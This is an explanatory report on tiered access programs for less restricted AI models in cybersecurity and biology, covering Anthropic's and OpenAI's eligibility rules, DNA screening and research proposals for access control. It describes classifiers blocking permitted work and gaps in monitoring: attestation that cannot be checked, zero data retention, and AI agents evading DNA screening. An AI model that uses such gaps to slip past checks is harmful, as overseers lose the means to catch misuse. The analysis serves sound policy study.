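A bug-bounty hunter looks for flaws in other companies' software and collects rewards for reporting them. To get Defense Access, a hunter who works alone needs a paid Claude plan, a physical government ID, a phone that can photograph their face, and a description of their work. Defense Access lets the hunter use Claude to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. To get a full exploit that shows how serious the flaw is, they need Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for, however good their record is.

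van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying in September, when the program still had a single level. He is a German blogger who reports security flaws in his spare time, and he offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. The application portal then listed basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as the program's uses. Someone applying alone today gets Mythos as well, but the first two of those uses now belong to a tier that is closed to individuals.

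Anthropic probably trusts organizations more because their staff might notice a colleague's misuse and because they have a business to lose, but the rule is only a rough test of this. Suppose the hunter registers a company, and the company gets public credit for finding a recent flaw with a CVE number, the standard catalog entry for software vulnerabilities. A testing firm can support its application with one such credit in its own name, and Anthropic sets no minimum staff size for firms that have one. The hunter would then be eligible to apply without having gained any colleagues, though the company would still have to attest to all the controls, including background checks, and Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

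A small testing firm has a harder time if it has no such credit. Other firms can use an accreditation, full membership in FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams) or authority to assign CVE numbers. A firm with none of these must supply four things:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
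- a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months

Two experienced testers who left a large employer last spring to start their own firm would fail on the first item alone. An older firm that has all four items still has to wait for a review, which is meant to take two weeks but currently takes longer. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.

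By default, members may use the program for work on their own code, products and systems, and for independent bug-bounty research and disclosure, but not for client work. To test a client's network, a firm must register the service separately and get another approval, which should take about another week.

Finally, a power company whose security team wants to investigate alerts, analyze malware and confirm flaws needs only Defense Access, because all of this work is defensive. The company gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes the work and attests to the basic controls. It can then add as many people as it likes. The whole process takes two days if Anthropic meets its target.

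Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, the highest tier, so the company would not qualify just because an attack on it could black out a city. This makes sense because anyone who broke into the company's account would get the account's permissions. Permission to attack power grids would make a break-in more dangerous without helping the company read its alerts.

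The company needs Red Team Access if its own red team, the staff who simulate attacks, wants to break into the office network. To get it, the company must provide its listing in a sector registry, evidence about the team, and evidence about the company's security program. For the security program, it can cite a legal security obligation in its sector, while other organizations would need something like an outside audit or a long-running bounty program. Being critical infrastructure therefore changes the evidence the company must provide, but not the tier. The red team has a case for Specialized Access only if it wants to attack the systems that run the grid and can show what Red Team Access prevents it from doing.

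Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing differently, largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. Existing members move into Specialized Access, the highest tier, and need no new approval for the models they already use. Some of them may never test a power grid or a flight system, so they hold that tier because of how they joined rather than what they want to do now.

Anthropic reviews every new applicant to that tier in depth "in collaboration with the US government". It does not explain what the government looks for or whether officials can veto an application. A European grid operator that wants to test its own network may be uncomfortable having to describe sensitive work to an American company and possibly to American officials. In October, Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

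Many operators need staff more than they need fewer filters. Two days after opening the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) announced a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. Todd gives figures from a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck that support this approach. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had reported, 2,736 had reached its public ledger and only 202 were marked as fixed.

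### What Anthropic refuses in every tier

Even with Specialized Access, a customer may not use Claude for mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. A grid operator's testers can therefore use Claude to look for a way into the control system, but not to damage a transformer to show that an attack would work. Red Team customers also face real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems, according to Pogorelec. The program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

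Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent. This will mostly catch careless attackers, since careful ones will claim to be running an authorized test.

Some facts about a customer can count against them at any tier. In October, Anthropic published a list of reasons an organization might not get access. It considers the laws where the organization operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities to another use or compel the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. An organization whose main business isn't defensive may also be ineligible.

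Anthropic's ownership rule for unsupported regions rests partly on the same worry about compulsion, but that rule has a fixed threshold, whereas Anthropic uses its judgment when admitting firms to this program. A firm can be an acceptable customer for ordinary Claude models and still be too risky for this program. Anthropic is cautious about military and police work but does not ban governments, since it has a list of evidence specifically for government red teams. A private firm that mostly protects a police force's computers might still have trouble getting in, even if it never helps the police hack anyone.

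Applicants can earn a certification, but they can do little about most of these factors, such as their country or main client. By December, Anthropic had removed the list from its help page, though there is no sign that it had stopped considering the factors. It now tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. An applicant rejected because of its country's laws may not know that a better certificate won't help.

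### Serving other people with the model

Anthropic's rules for members who serve customers depend mainly on how much control those customers get over the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone with direct access can keep trying to steer a model toward harmful work, while someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to misuse it.

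The safest arrangement is what Anthropic calls a managed service. A testing firm's own staff use Claude on a client's systems and give the client only finished work they have reviewed, such as a report. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. To get approval, the firm explains how the service runs and who operates the model, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off.

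In a constrained product, customers use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. For example, a security company might sell a program that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, but gives the customer no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic was not yet reviewing these products in October. By December, it was accepting applications for defensive ones, as long as data retention stayed on.

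An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as a chatbot that passes their questions to Claude. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product, and a member who serves customers without that approval can lose access to the program.

This division is a little like correspondent banking, where a bank relies on another bank to check that bank's customers. Anthropic relies on a testing firm to know its clients, but it doesn't yet trust any company to choose who may prompt the less restricted model. People who use Claude through another company's platform can apply directly to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access, if the platform takes part. Anthropic then checks these users itself, which a correspondent bank usually does not have to do.

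The weak point of a managed service is the client. A client could hire an honest testing firm to "test" a competitor's network, and the firm's report on how to break in would be useful even without access to the model. The firm has to make sure the client owns or runs the systems, which reputable testers do anyway because attacking a stranger's network is usually a crime.

Constrained products have a similar weakness. Since August, Anthropic has let Enterprise customers run its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5. The company that makes the hospital's records software could use it to find flaws in its own code. But a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker, so Anthropic depends on customers scanning only code they own. The hospital probably couldn't use the service for the records software, because software suppliers rarely give customers the source code.

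### Keeping records of the work

The program's data retention requirement matters most in the higher tiers, because a Red Team customer can carry out a whole attack without being blocked, and the retained records may be the only way to learn of it.

Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program internally with zero data retention. A company could in principle have both Red Team Access and zero retention, which would leave Anthropic without effective classifiers or stored prompts to rely on. Anthropic does not publish how many members have both. It may know these members better than most customers because they had to get the exemption first, but knowing a customer at the start doesn't help much if someone later steals an employee's login.

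The exception has an odd result on Amazon Bedrock, where the program is open only to organizations with a retention exemption, whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. This is because the program by default requires Anthropic's staff to review warnings from automated systems, and Bedrock doesn't yet let them do so.

Anthropic plans to solve this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines monitoring with storage in the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Pogorelec reported in October that it would arrive later in the fall, but in early December it was still not generally available. Until it is, a hospital without an exemption can join only if it lets Anthropic keep its prompts.

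### Attested and verified controls

Customers attest to many of the controls in the table, meaning they declare that they have them. Anthropic can check some of these controls through its own software. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a customer turns the program on for particular workspaces, which are separate areas of its account, and that a workspace gets no access until it meets the program's requirements. The Console also counts the approved users. Its rule on access keys is stricter than the attestation for Red Team customers, who promise to replace their keys every seven days but must turn keys off entirely in the Console.

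Anthropic's software can't detect whether a firm ran background checks on its testers or whether a tester's laptop belongs to the firm. Authorization for a test is also hard to check. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic describes no check on individual tests.

Attestation is still better than nothing, because honest customers learn what Anthropic expects and those who ignore the rules can't as easily claim ignorance. Some applicants also provide outside evidence. In-house red teams can submit a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over several months. Small firms often can't afford such audits, so Anthropic shouldn't require them from everyone. But it could ask a few randomly chosen members each year for the paperwork from a recent test, which would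 make lying riskier without adding work for the others.

### Proofs that favor established firms

Large companies may already have most of what Anthropic asks for. For example, the cybersecurity section of a company's annual report counts as proof of its security program. An accredited testing firm can link to its entry in a public register. A firm without such a credential has to assemble the four items described above, and Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

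Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that cybersecurity companies, which used to compete mainly through talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete through access to models. A new firm that can't use the less restricted Claude may work more slowly than an accredited rival, lose contracts to it, and then find it harder to get the client reference that Anthropic wants.

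The proofs favor established firms partly because they are hard to fake. Anyone can register a company and put up a website in a day, but a criminal posing as a small testing firm needs a year-old registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Some such barrier is reasonable, given how little the classifiers block in the second tier. The one-year rule is the hardest part to defend, since a company's age is little evidence of what its founders are like. Anthropic could let new firms provide further evidence about their testers instead, such as references from past employers.

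Anthropic has made the first tier much easier to enter. Joining costs nothing beyond a paid plan, and applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait. But Pogorelec describes the eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which a student looking for a first flaw doesn't have.

### Blocks and withdrawals after approval

Anthropic acknowledges that approved customers in every tier may still see the model refuse work that their tier allows. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic has not published how often either happens. The test with 50 attempts doesn't measure either rate, because it used attacks that Defense Access is meant to stop. A more useful test for defenders would measure how often the classifiers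 interrupt the malware analysis and vulnerability checks that the tier is supposed to permit.

The cause of a block can also be hard to find. According to van de Meer, the classifiers scan everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Before he applied, they had interrupted him several times while he was tracking down a crash in the FreeBSD operating system. When a member is blocked, the request may have been outside their tier, the classifiers may have raised a false alarm, or an administrator may have forgotten to turn on the member's access.

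User limits can cause a more sudden interruption. Every administrator of an organization's Console account counts toward the limit of 75 or 25. If the organization goes over, all its workspaces lose access to the program until it is back under the limit, so adding one administrator too many could stop a red team mid-test.

Anthropic can also cut off a member at its sole discretion when it sees a violation of its policies. It needs to be able to act quickly, because a thief with a Red Team account could do serious damage while the company gathered proof. But legitimate penetration testing looks much like an attack, so some of the customers it cuts off will be innocent. Losing access could be very expensive for a testing firm with a signed contract and a deadline.

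In July, Anthropic offered a form for appealing mistaken rejections and blocks. Its December help page explains how rejected applicants can reapply but describes no appeal for members who lose access. Anthropic could keep the power to suspend accounts immediately and still promise customers a reason and a human review within a few days.

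## Access to biology capabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their less restricted biology access for organizations, and they rely heavily on those organizations to supervise the scientists who use it. Biologists who work alone have no option comparable to the lowest tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity program, which independent bug-bounty hunters can join.

### OpenAI's mainline models and GPT-Rosalind

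OpenAI runs two biology programs with separate reviews. An organization that wants to use the company's mainline models for biological work fills in the *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and the authority to act for the organization, and the research must fit the institution's mission. A cancer institute that wants help designing a diagnostic test should meet that last condition easily, while a shipping company with the same request would need to explain how the work fits its mission.

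Organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models trained for life-science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers that GPT-Rosalind had by November 2026.

| Access | Models | Intended work | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mainline models | Research described in the approved application | Its own application |
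| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 with safeguards specific to the tier | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments | GPT-Rosalind application |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of customers, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Frontier biological work | Further review, even for Discovery customers |

OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly than Research customers, although Research customers have the stronger models. In cybersecurity, customers who want fewer filters usually have to accept more monitoring. In biology, a stricter initial review seems to replace some of the later monitoring, so a mistake in that review could do more damage.

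The June version of the model already depended heavily on choosing the right customers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". It says OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automated systems to block unsafe answers in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI looks for misuse after the fact, using classifiers, account information and sometimes specialist reviewers.

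The gain in skill was smaller. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory problems, compared with 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives the specialist model 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% in genomics, against 20.4%. The specialist model did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, because OpenAI had not specifically trained it in virology. The main difference between the models is how much each will refuse. Both are rated High for biology, so, as with OpenAI's security models, the rating alone does not explain why one is restricted and the other is on general sale.

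### What a laboratory has to promise

During the research preview, applicants for GPT-Rosalind filled in OpenAI's *Request access* form. They had to show that their research had a clear public benefit, that they could control who used the model, and that a named person was accountable for safety. The person applying then went through a government ID check and supplied basic business information.

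OpenAI also verifies the businesses of non-government applicants and screens them for compliance problems. Government bodies have a separate pathway for approved work in areas such as public health and biodefense. Two customers who want the same model can therefore face different checks, which makes this a combined trigger.

Under OpenAI's contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research, a customer may use the program only for the activities in its approved application, which can include vaccine development, genomics, clinical work and supervised teaching. For example, a university approved to study antibiotic resistance should tell OpenAI before one of its groups starts work on viral proteins. Giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach.

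OpenAI also asks the customer to attest that it has ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel, and basic controls on insider risk (the danger that an authorized person misuses their position). These controls can include regular reviews of who has access and, where appropriate, background checks. The customer must name someone to oversee use of the program and watch for insider threats.

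If the customer suspects misuse, unauthorized access or a violation of the terms, it must notify OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

The customer also agrees to indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its costs if a third party makes a claim because someone used the customer's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The wording covers any use of the approved credentials, so a university might have to pay even if the violation involved a student's stolen login.

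OpenAI approves the laboratory, and the laboratory mostly decides which scientists need the model, so OpenAI relies on an intermediary, as banks do in correspondent banking. The terms give the laboratory good reasons to choose carefully, but they also give it a reason to hesitate before reporting a problem, because it could lose its access and draw attention to a claim it would have to pay. Failing to report a problem breaks the contract, but OpenAI may never find out about it.

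### Why the companies rely on institutions

Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses already have oversight that an AI company can build on. A biosafety committee typically reviews risky experiments before they start, and the institution controls who can enter the laboratory and handle the samples. Few people do legitimate virology at home, so a rule that admitted only organizations would exclude few legitimate users. The same rule would shut out many good defenders in cybersecurity, where there is less oversight to build on and a skilled bug-bounty hunter may need only a laptop.

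Biology also differs from cybersecurity in the harm that companies fear. If OpenAI approves a criminal for its cybersecurity program, the likely result is a break-in or an extortion attempt. Such crimes are serious but common enough for the company to learn from them. An engineered epidemic would be far rarer and could kill a great many people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed that it worked. AI companies therefore have few real cases on which to test their monitoring, and they can't wait for a disaster to reveal its gaps. This is a good reason to demand more proof before granting access.

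Biosafety oversight covers only part of the problem, however. Chan and colleagues distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which concerns the deliberate or unauthorized creation and release of harmful agents. A committee set up to prevent accidents may not notice a deceptive colleague, and it may have nothing to review while a scientist is only asking a model questions. OpenAI's insider-risk terms are meant to help with this, since the usual checks on an institution would not catch a dishonest employee of a respected laboratory.

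Scientific credentials are also not enough to establish that a user's work is safe. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists did not necessarily want weapons, and at least one of the projects had explicit medical goals. But a provider that checked only whether these users were real scientists would have learned little about the danger of their work.

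### Anthropic's route to Mythos

Anthropic first loosened the biology filter on its public model, Claude Fable 5. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%. The filter still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. After the change, a botanist studying drought resistance had much less reason to seek special access, but a vaccine laboratory studying viral proteins could still be blocked.

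Later that month, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) acknowledged that researchers in biology and chemistry had been limited to Opus-class models. The company was working with the US government on a program to give these researchers access to Mythos, and enrolling the first participants. By November, organizations doing beneficial biomedical work could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

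Anthropic uses a capability trigger for most biologists, who face extra scrutiny only if their questions fall in a restricted area. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 score nearly the same on scientific research tasks, which suggests that many of these biologists lose little by staying with the public model. Virologists probably lose much more, because their questions are concentrated in the areas that the filter blocks.

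The US government's part in the August program may make some foreign institutions wary. A French vaccine laboratory, for example, might not want American officials to learn about its unpublished research.

### Researchers without the right institution

Neither OpenAI program lets an independent researcher qualify by proving that they know biology. Suppose an experienced virologist retires from a university and continues to analyze published virus sequences at home. They could register a company and apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, but OpenAI would ask the company to name someone to watch for insider threats, and the virologist would be the only person in it.

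The virologist can still use OpenAI's ordinary models and Rosalind Workbench, a set of scientific tools and data viewers that does not require access to GPT-Rosalind. These may be enough to organize sequences or check data quality, but they don't help if the ordinary model refuses to answer a question about how a virus evades antibodies.

OpenAI also restricted access by location. In April, it launched GPT‑Rosalind only for qualified Enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early customers included Amgen and Moderna. A European drug company could not join, however good its controls were. This restriction applied only to GPT‑Rosalind, whereas Anthropic's ownership rule applies to every model. In June, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and began offering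 a managed workspace to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account.

Price has since become a separate obstacle. GPT-Rosalind left its research preview in September, and published prices took effect on October 5. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced an academic plan with sponsored access, but only labs at American universities can apply. A similar lab in Brazil has to apply through the institutional route and pay.

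The one exception for researchers elsewhere is sponsored access, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as open to qualified applicants anywhere, including academic and nonprofit teams. The Brazilian laboratory could apply if it were building an early-warning system for outbreaks, but probably not if it studied inherited heart disease.

The academic plan has limits for American laboratories too. It does not include the API, which would let a laboratory build the model into its own software, and OpenAI's enterprise privacy arrangements don't automatically apply. Approval covers only one laboratory, so other laboratories at the same institution have to apply separately.

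Scientists can get ordinary Claude access much more easily. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world for a year. These make Claude cheaper for a laboratory in Brazil, but they don't give it a less restricted model.

### Which capabilities deserve a check

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's assessments, explains that a model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons.

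Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold. The model could give specific, usable information and save even experts a good deal of time. Anthropic still put the risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible", partly because it had added real-time classifiers and controlled who could get exemptions from them. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as reaching the lower threshold too, so restricting only Mythos would not resolve the concern.

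In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

The two thresholds may need different access checks. Requiring users to belong to a recognized laboratory would keep out most people with only basic training. It would work less well against novel weapons, because the people most able to develop them would probably be trained scientists, and some of them could pass the check. If a future model reaches the higher threshold, the companies will need to know more about each project and what individual scientists do with the model.

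*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested the danger from beginners directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks modeled parts of the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group made modestly more progress on some intermediate steps.

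The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people finished in either group. It also tested models from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview, and its results can't be applied to people with scientific training. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with university-level knowledge of biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

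Other evidence suggests that AI helps much more with computer-based work. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialties. According to another analysis in their review, people overstate the importance of hands-on know-how, and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA.

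These results conflict less than they may seem to, because someone can get excellent advice and still contaminate the cell cultures. But the trial is too weak a basis for removing biology safeguards, especially since models have improved so much. The computer studies support checks on specific kinds of help, such as troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses, and give much less reason to check everyone who asks about biology. Anthropic's August change moved toward these more specific checks.

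### Checks by DNA suppliers

If AI helps most with design and planning, it makes sense to add another check when a design becomes physical material. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks more closely at who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

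This scheme uses a capability trigger followed by a customer check. A university can order an ordinary plant gene with little scrutiny, but an order for part of a dangerous virus prompts questions even if it comes from the same university. The scheme works much like a safety classifier that sends a restricted request to a reviewer.

A DNA supplier has some advantages over an AI company. It knows exactly which sequence the buyer wants, and it has time to ask questions because it must make and ship the product, whereas a model may answer within seconds. Screening also works no matter which software produced the design, which matters because many biological AI tools are freely available. In one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so their developers had no practical way to check every user.

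DNA screening can still miss hazards. Suppliers have largely relied on checking orders for similarity to known hazards, but AI can design a quite different sequence with the same function. In a test called ABC-Bench, every AI agent beat the median human expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening. Benchtop machines also let some laboratories make DNA without sending each order to an outside supplier.

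GPT-Rosalind may help with the first of these problems. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first organizations in OpenAI's biodefense program, is developing screening based on what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. Fourth Eon's scientists need a model that will discuss dangerous sequences, which is one reason OpenAI can't block the whole subject.

American rules on screening DNA orders have largely been conditions on research funding. Under a White House framework issued in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and checked that customers ordering sequences of concern were legitimate. The framework did not require this of privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. In September 2026, Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps in American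 protection against biological misuse.

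## Proposals to match access to capability, by model or by request

Anthropic and OpenAI built their access programs one subject at a time and often changed the rules within months. Researchers have proposed more general ways to decide who should get which capabilities. Some proposals set conditions for using a whole model, based on its capabilities. Others would give everyone the same model and check a user's credentials only when an answer would contain restricted knowledge.

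### Access to a whole model

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, published *Asymmetry by Design* in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The paper proposes differential access, which means shaping who can use AI's cybersecurity skills so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

A developer would first rate the model. IAPS suggests using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that compares models with people, from no skill through apprentice and expert to a well-resourced state. If a model works like an apprentice in one area of hacking and like a state's hackers in another, the developer would use the higher rating. The scale ranks models but doesn't provide a unit of capability.

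The rating helps the developer decide how selective to be. For low-risk models, IAPS recommends promoting access by offering the model openly and encouraging defenders to adopt it. For medium-risk models, it recommends managing access, so that customers must pass checks and more trusted customers get more access. For the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, it recommends denying access by default and admitting only a few selected defenders. IAPS treats the three approaches as a continuum and leaves developers to judge when to move from one to the next.

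The developer chooses among defenders by considering how much others depend on an organization (which IAPS calls "criticality") and how well the organization protects itself and could use AI ("maturity").

| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many energy and water companies | First, with extra support |
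| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Security researchers | Second |

This is a combined trigger, because the model's abilities determine how selective the developer is and the customer's position determines who gets access. The hospital with the flaw in its records software would probably count as a low-maturity critical actor, which would put it ahead of a gifted independent researcher. But IAPS also advises developers to give advanced capabilities only to organizations that meet a baseline for security. A hospital with old systems and a tiny security team might not meet that baseline, so it could be refused access despite its priority.

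In one of the four example schemes in the IAPS report, the owner of a very capable model, perhaps a government, keeps tight control of it and uses it to run simulated attacks for other organizations. The hospital would learn whether its flaw is exploitable without using the model. The owner would have to confirm that the hospital runs the system being tested, but would not need to trust the hospital's staff with a tool for writing exploits.

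Another example would let many independent researchers generate exploits under monitoring, whereas only organizations can apply for that level of access under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Project Glasswing closely resembles a third example, a small coalition of keystone defenders.

Organizations that get access to a model may still be unable to afford to use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which is a serious obstacle for a hospital. The paper calls for developers and governments to supply cheaper models as well. It also warns that a restricted model is an attractive target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. The reported use of Mythos Preview through a contractor's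 access suggests that this worry is reasonable.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers AI in general and bases its tiers on the system rather than the defender. The first tier, for learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone may download or use anonymously. The second is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. The third contains the most capable systems and is open only to vetted organizations with a suitable purpose.

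An assessor would give each system a tier on four measures, and the highest would count:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)

Autonomy is how freely a system acts without a person's approval, and domain reflects how much harm it could do where people use it. For example, a modest model that ran a water plant's pumps for days on its own would belong in the top tier, even if it could not write an exploit. A developer could not move a powerful model down a tier by declaring it was for education.

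Taking the highest result is cautious, because a low score on one measure can't offset a high score on another. But it also groups together models with very different risks. The water-plant model mainly needs reliable supervision, while a model that writes exploits needs trustworthy customers, so the same access conditions may suit one of them badly.

MAIAM also includes a mathematical rule that caps how widely a developer may offer a system, on a scale from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it). The cap may never rise as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. A regulator could use the rule to spot an inconsistent policy, such as one that gave a stronger but otherwise identical model to more people. The rule contains no values for particular systems, so the regulator could not use it to work out how many people should get either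 model.

The two proposals also differ over who decides. IAPS wrote mainly for developers, whereas MAIAM would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access. Such a shared standard might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government had no common way to judge a jailbreak. It would still depend on early-stage tests of dangerous capabilities and on cooperation between countries, since a developer in another country could publish the weights of a similar model.

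Both schemes treat a model largely as one package. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, object that a user then gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker at everything. A vaccine laboratory that needs help with virology has no use for hacking skills, and a student who fails the check for virology might still want the best help with an essay.

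### Checking credentials answer by answer

Wybitul's 2025 framework avoids that choice by deciding access one answer at a time. It has five steps, which the question about viral surface proteins can illustrate:

1. **Define content categories.** Experts break dangerous activities down into pieces of knowledge. For growing a dangerous microbe, these might include how to obtain it, how to cultivate it, how to purify it and how to use the equipment. The experts then rate each piece by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. In Wybitul's example, the viral protein question falls in the high-risk category.
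2. **Attach a verification to each category.** Basic biology needs none, gene-editing protocols need an identity check, and the viral protein answer needs a biosafety certificate.
3. **Classify the answer.** Software checks the model's output as the model produces it. A clever cover story in the prompt therefore does not change the category, as long as the software recognizes what the answer contains.
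4. **Check the user's credentials.** The system looks up whether this user has already supplied the certificate.
5. **Respond.** An immunologist with a certificate gets the answer. A user without one learns which certificate is missing. If the software is unsure about the category, the system can answer but keep extra records, or hold the answer for review.

The identity check for medium-risk answers would cost under $2 per user and would mainly serve to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. The biosafety certificate provides better evidence, because an official body has already judged that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly. But not every country issues them. Wybitul suggests that providers approve some researchers by hand until they find a better solution, which could also help the retired virologist who studies published virus sequences at home.

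To estimate the burden of verification, Wybitul imagined a badly designed system that required it for every question about pathogens. This would affect about 0.85% of queries, based on a search for terms such as "virus", "genom" and "immune" in the topic labels of a million conversations with Claude. Some search terms, such as "neuro", have little to do with pathogens, so the figure may be too high for this sample.

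However, the sample covered only the free and Pro versions of Claude's consumer service. It excluded laboratories that use Claude through their own software, and these laboratories probably ask about pathogens much more often. An average also obscures how unevenly the check would affect users. Most people would never notice it, while a virologist might trigger it all day until they successfully verified once.

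Wybitul did not build or test the framework. Companies already have its basic parts in the classifiers that sort requests and the access programs that verify users. But the framework would also need software that can tell many categories of knowledge apart, and nobody had shown that any of the suggested methods could do this reliably.

### Separating a capability inside the model

A safety classifier has to work quickly, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors and can miss a disguised answer. Wybitul therefore also suggested storing restricted knowledge in separate parts of the model. If an attacker tried to avoid detection by keeping the virology part from switching on, the model could not use its virology knowledge to answer.

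In 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and working with Anthropic, tested a related method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model consists of many layers of artificial neurons. GRAM adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to these layers, one for each sensitive subject.

The modules specialize because of how the model is trained. The virology module always learns from virology papers, but the general part of the model learns from them only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). The general part always learns from ordinary text. Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in the virology module. The training software also occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it. A provider could then leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else.

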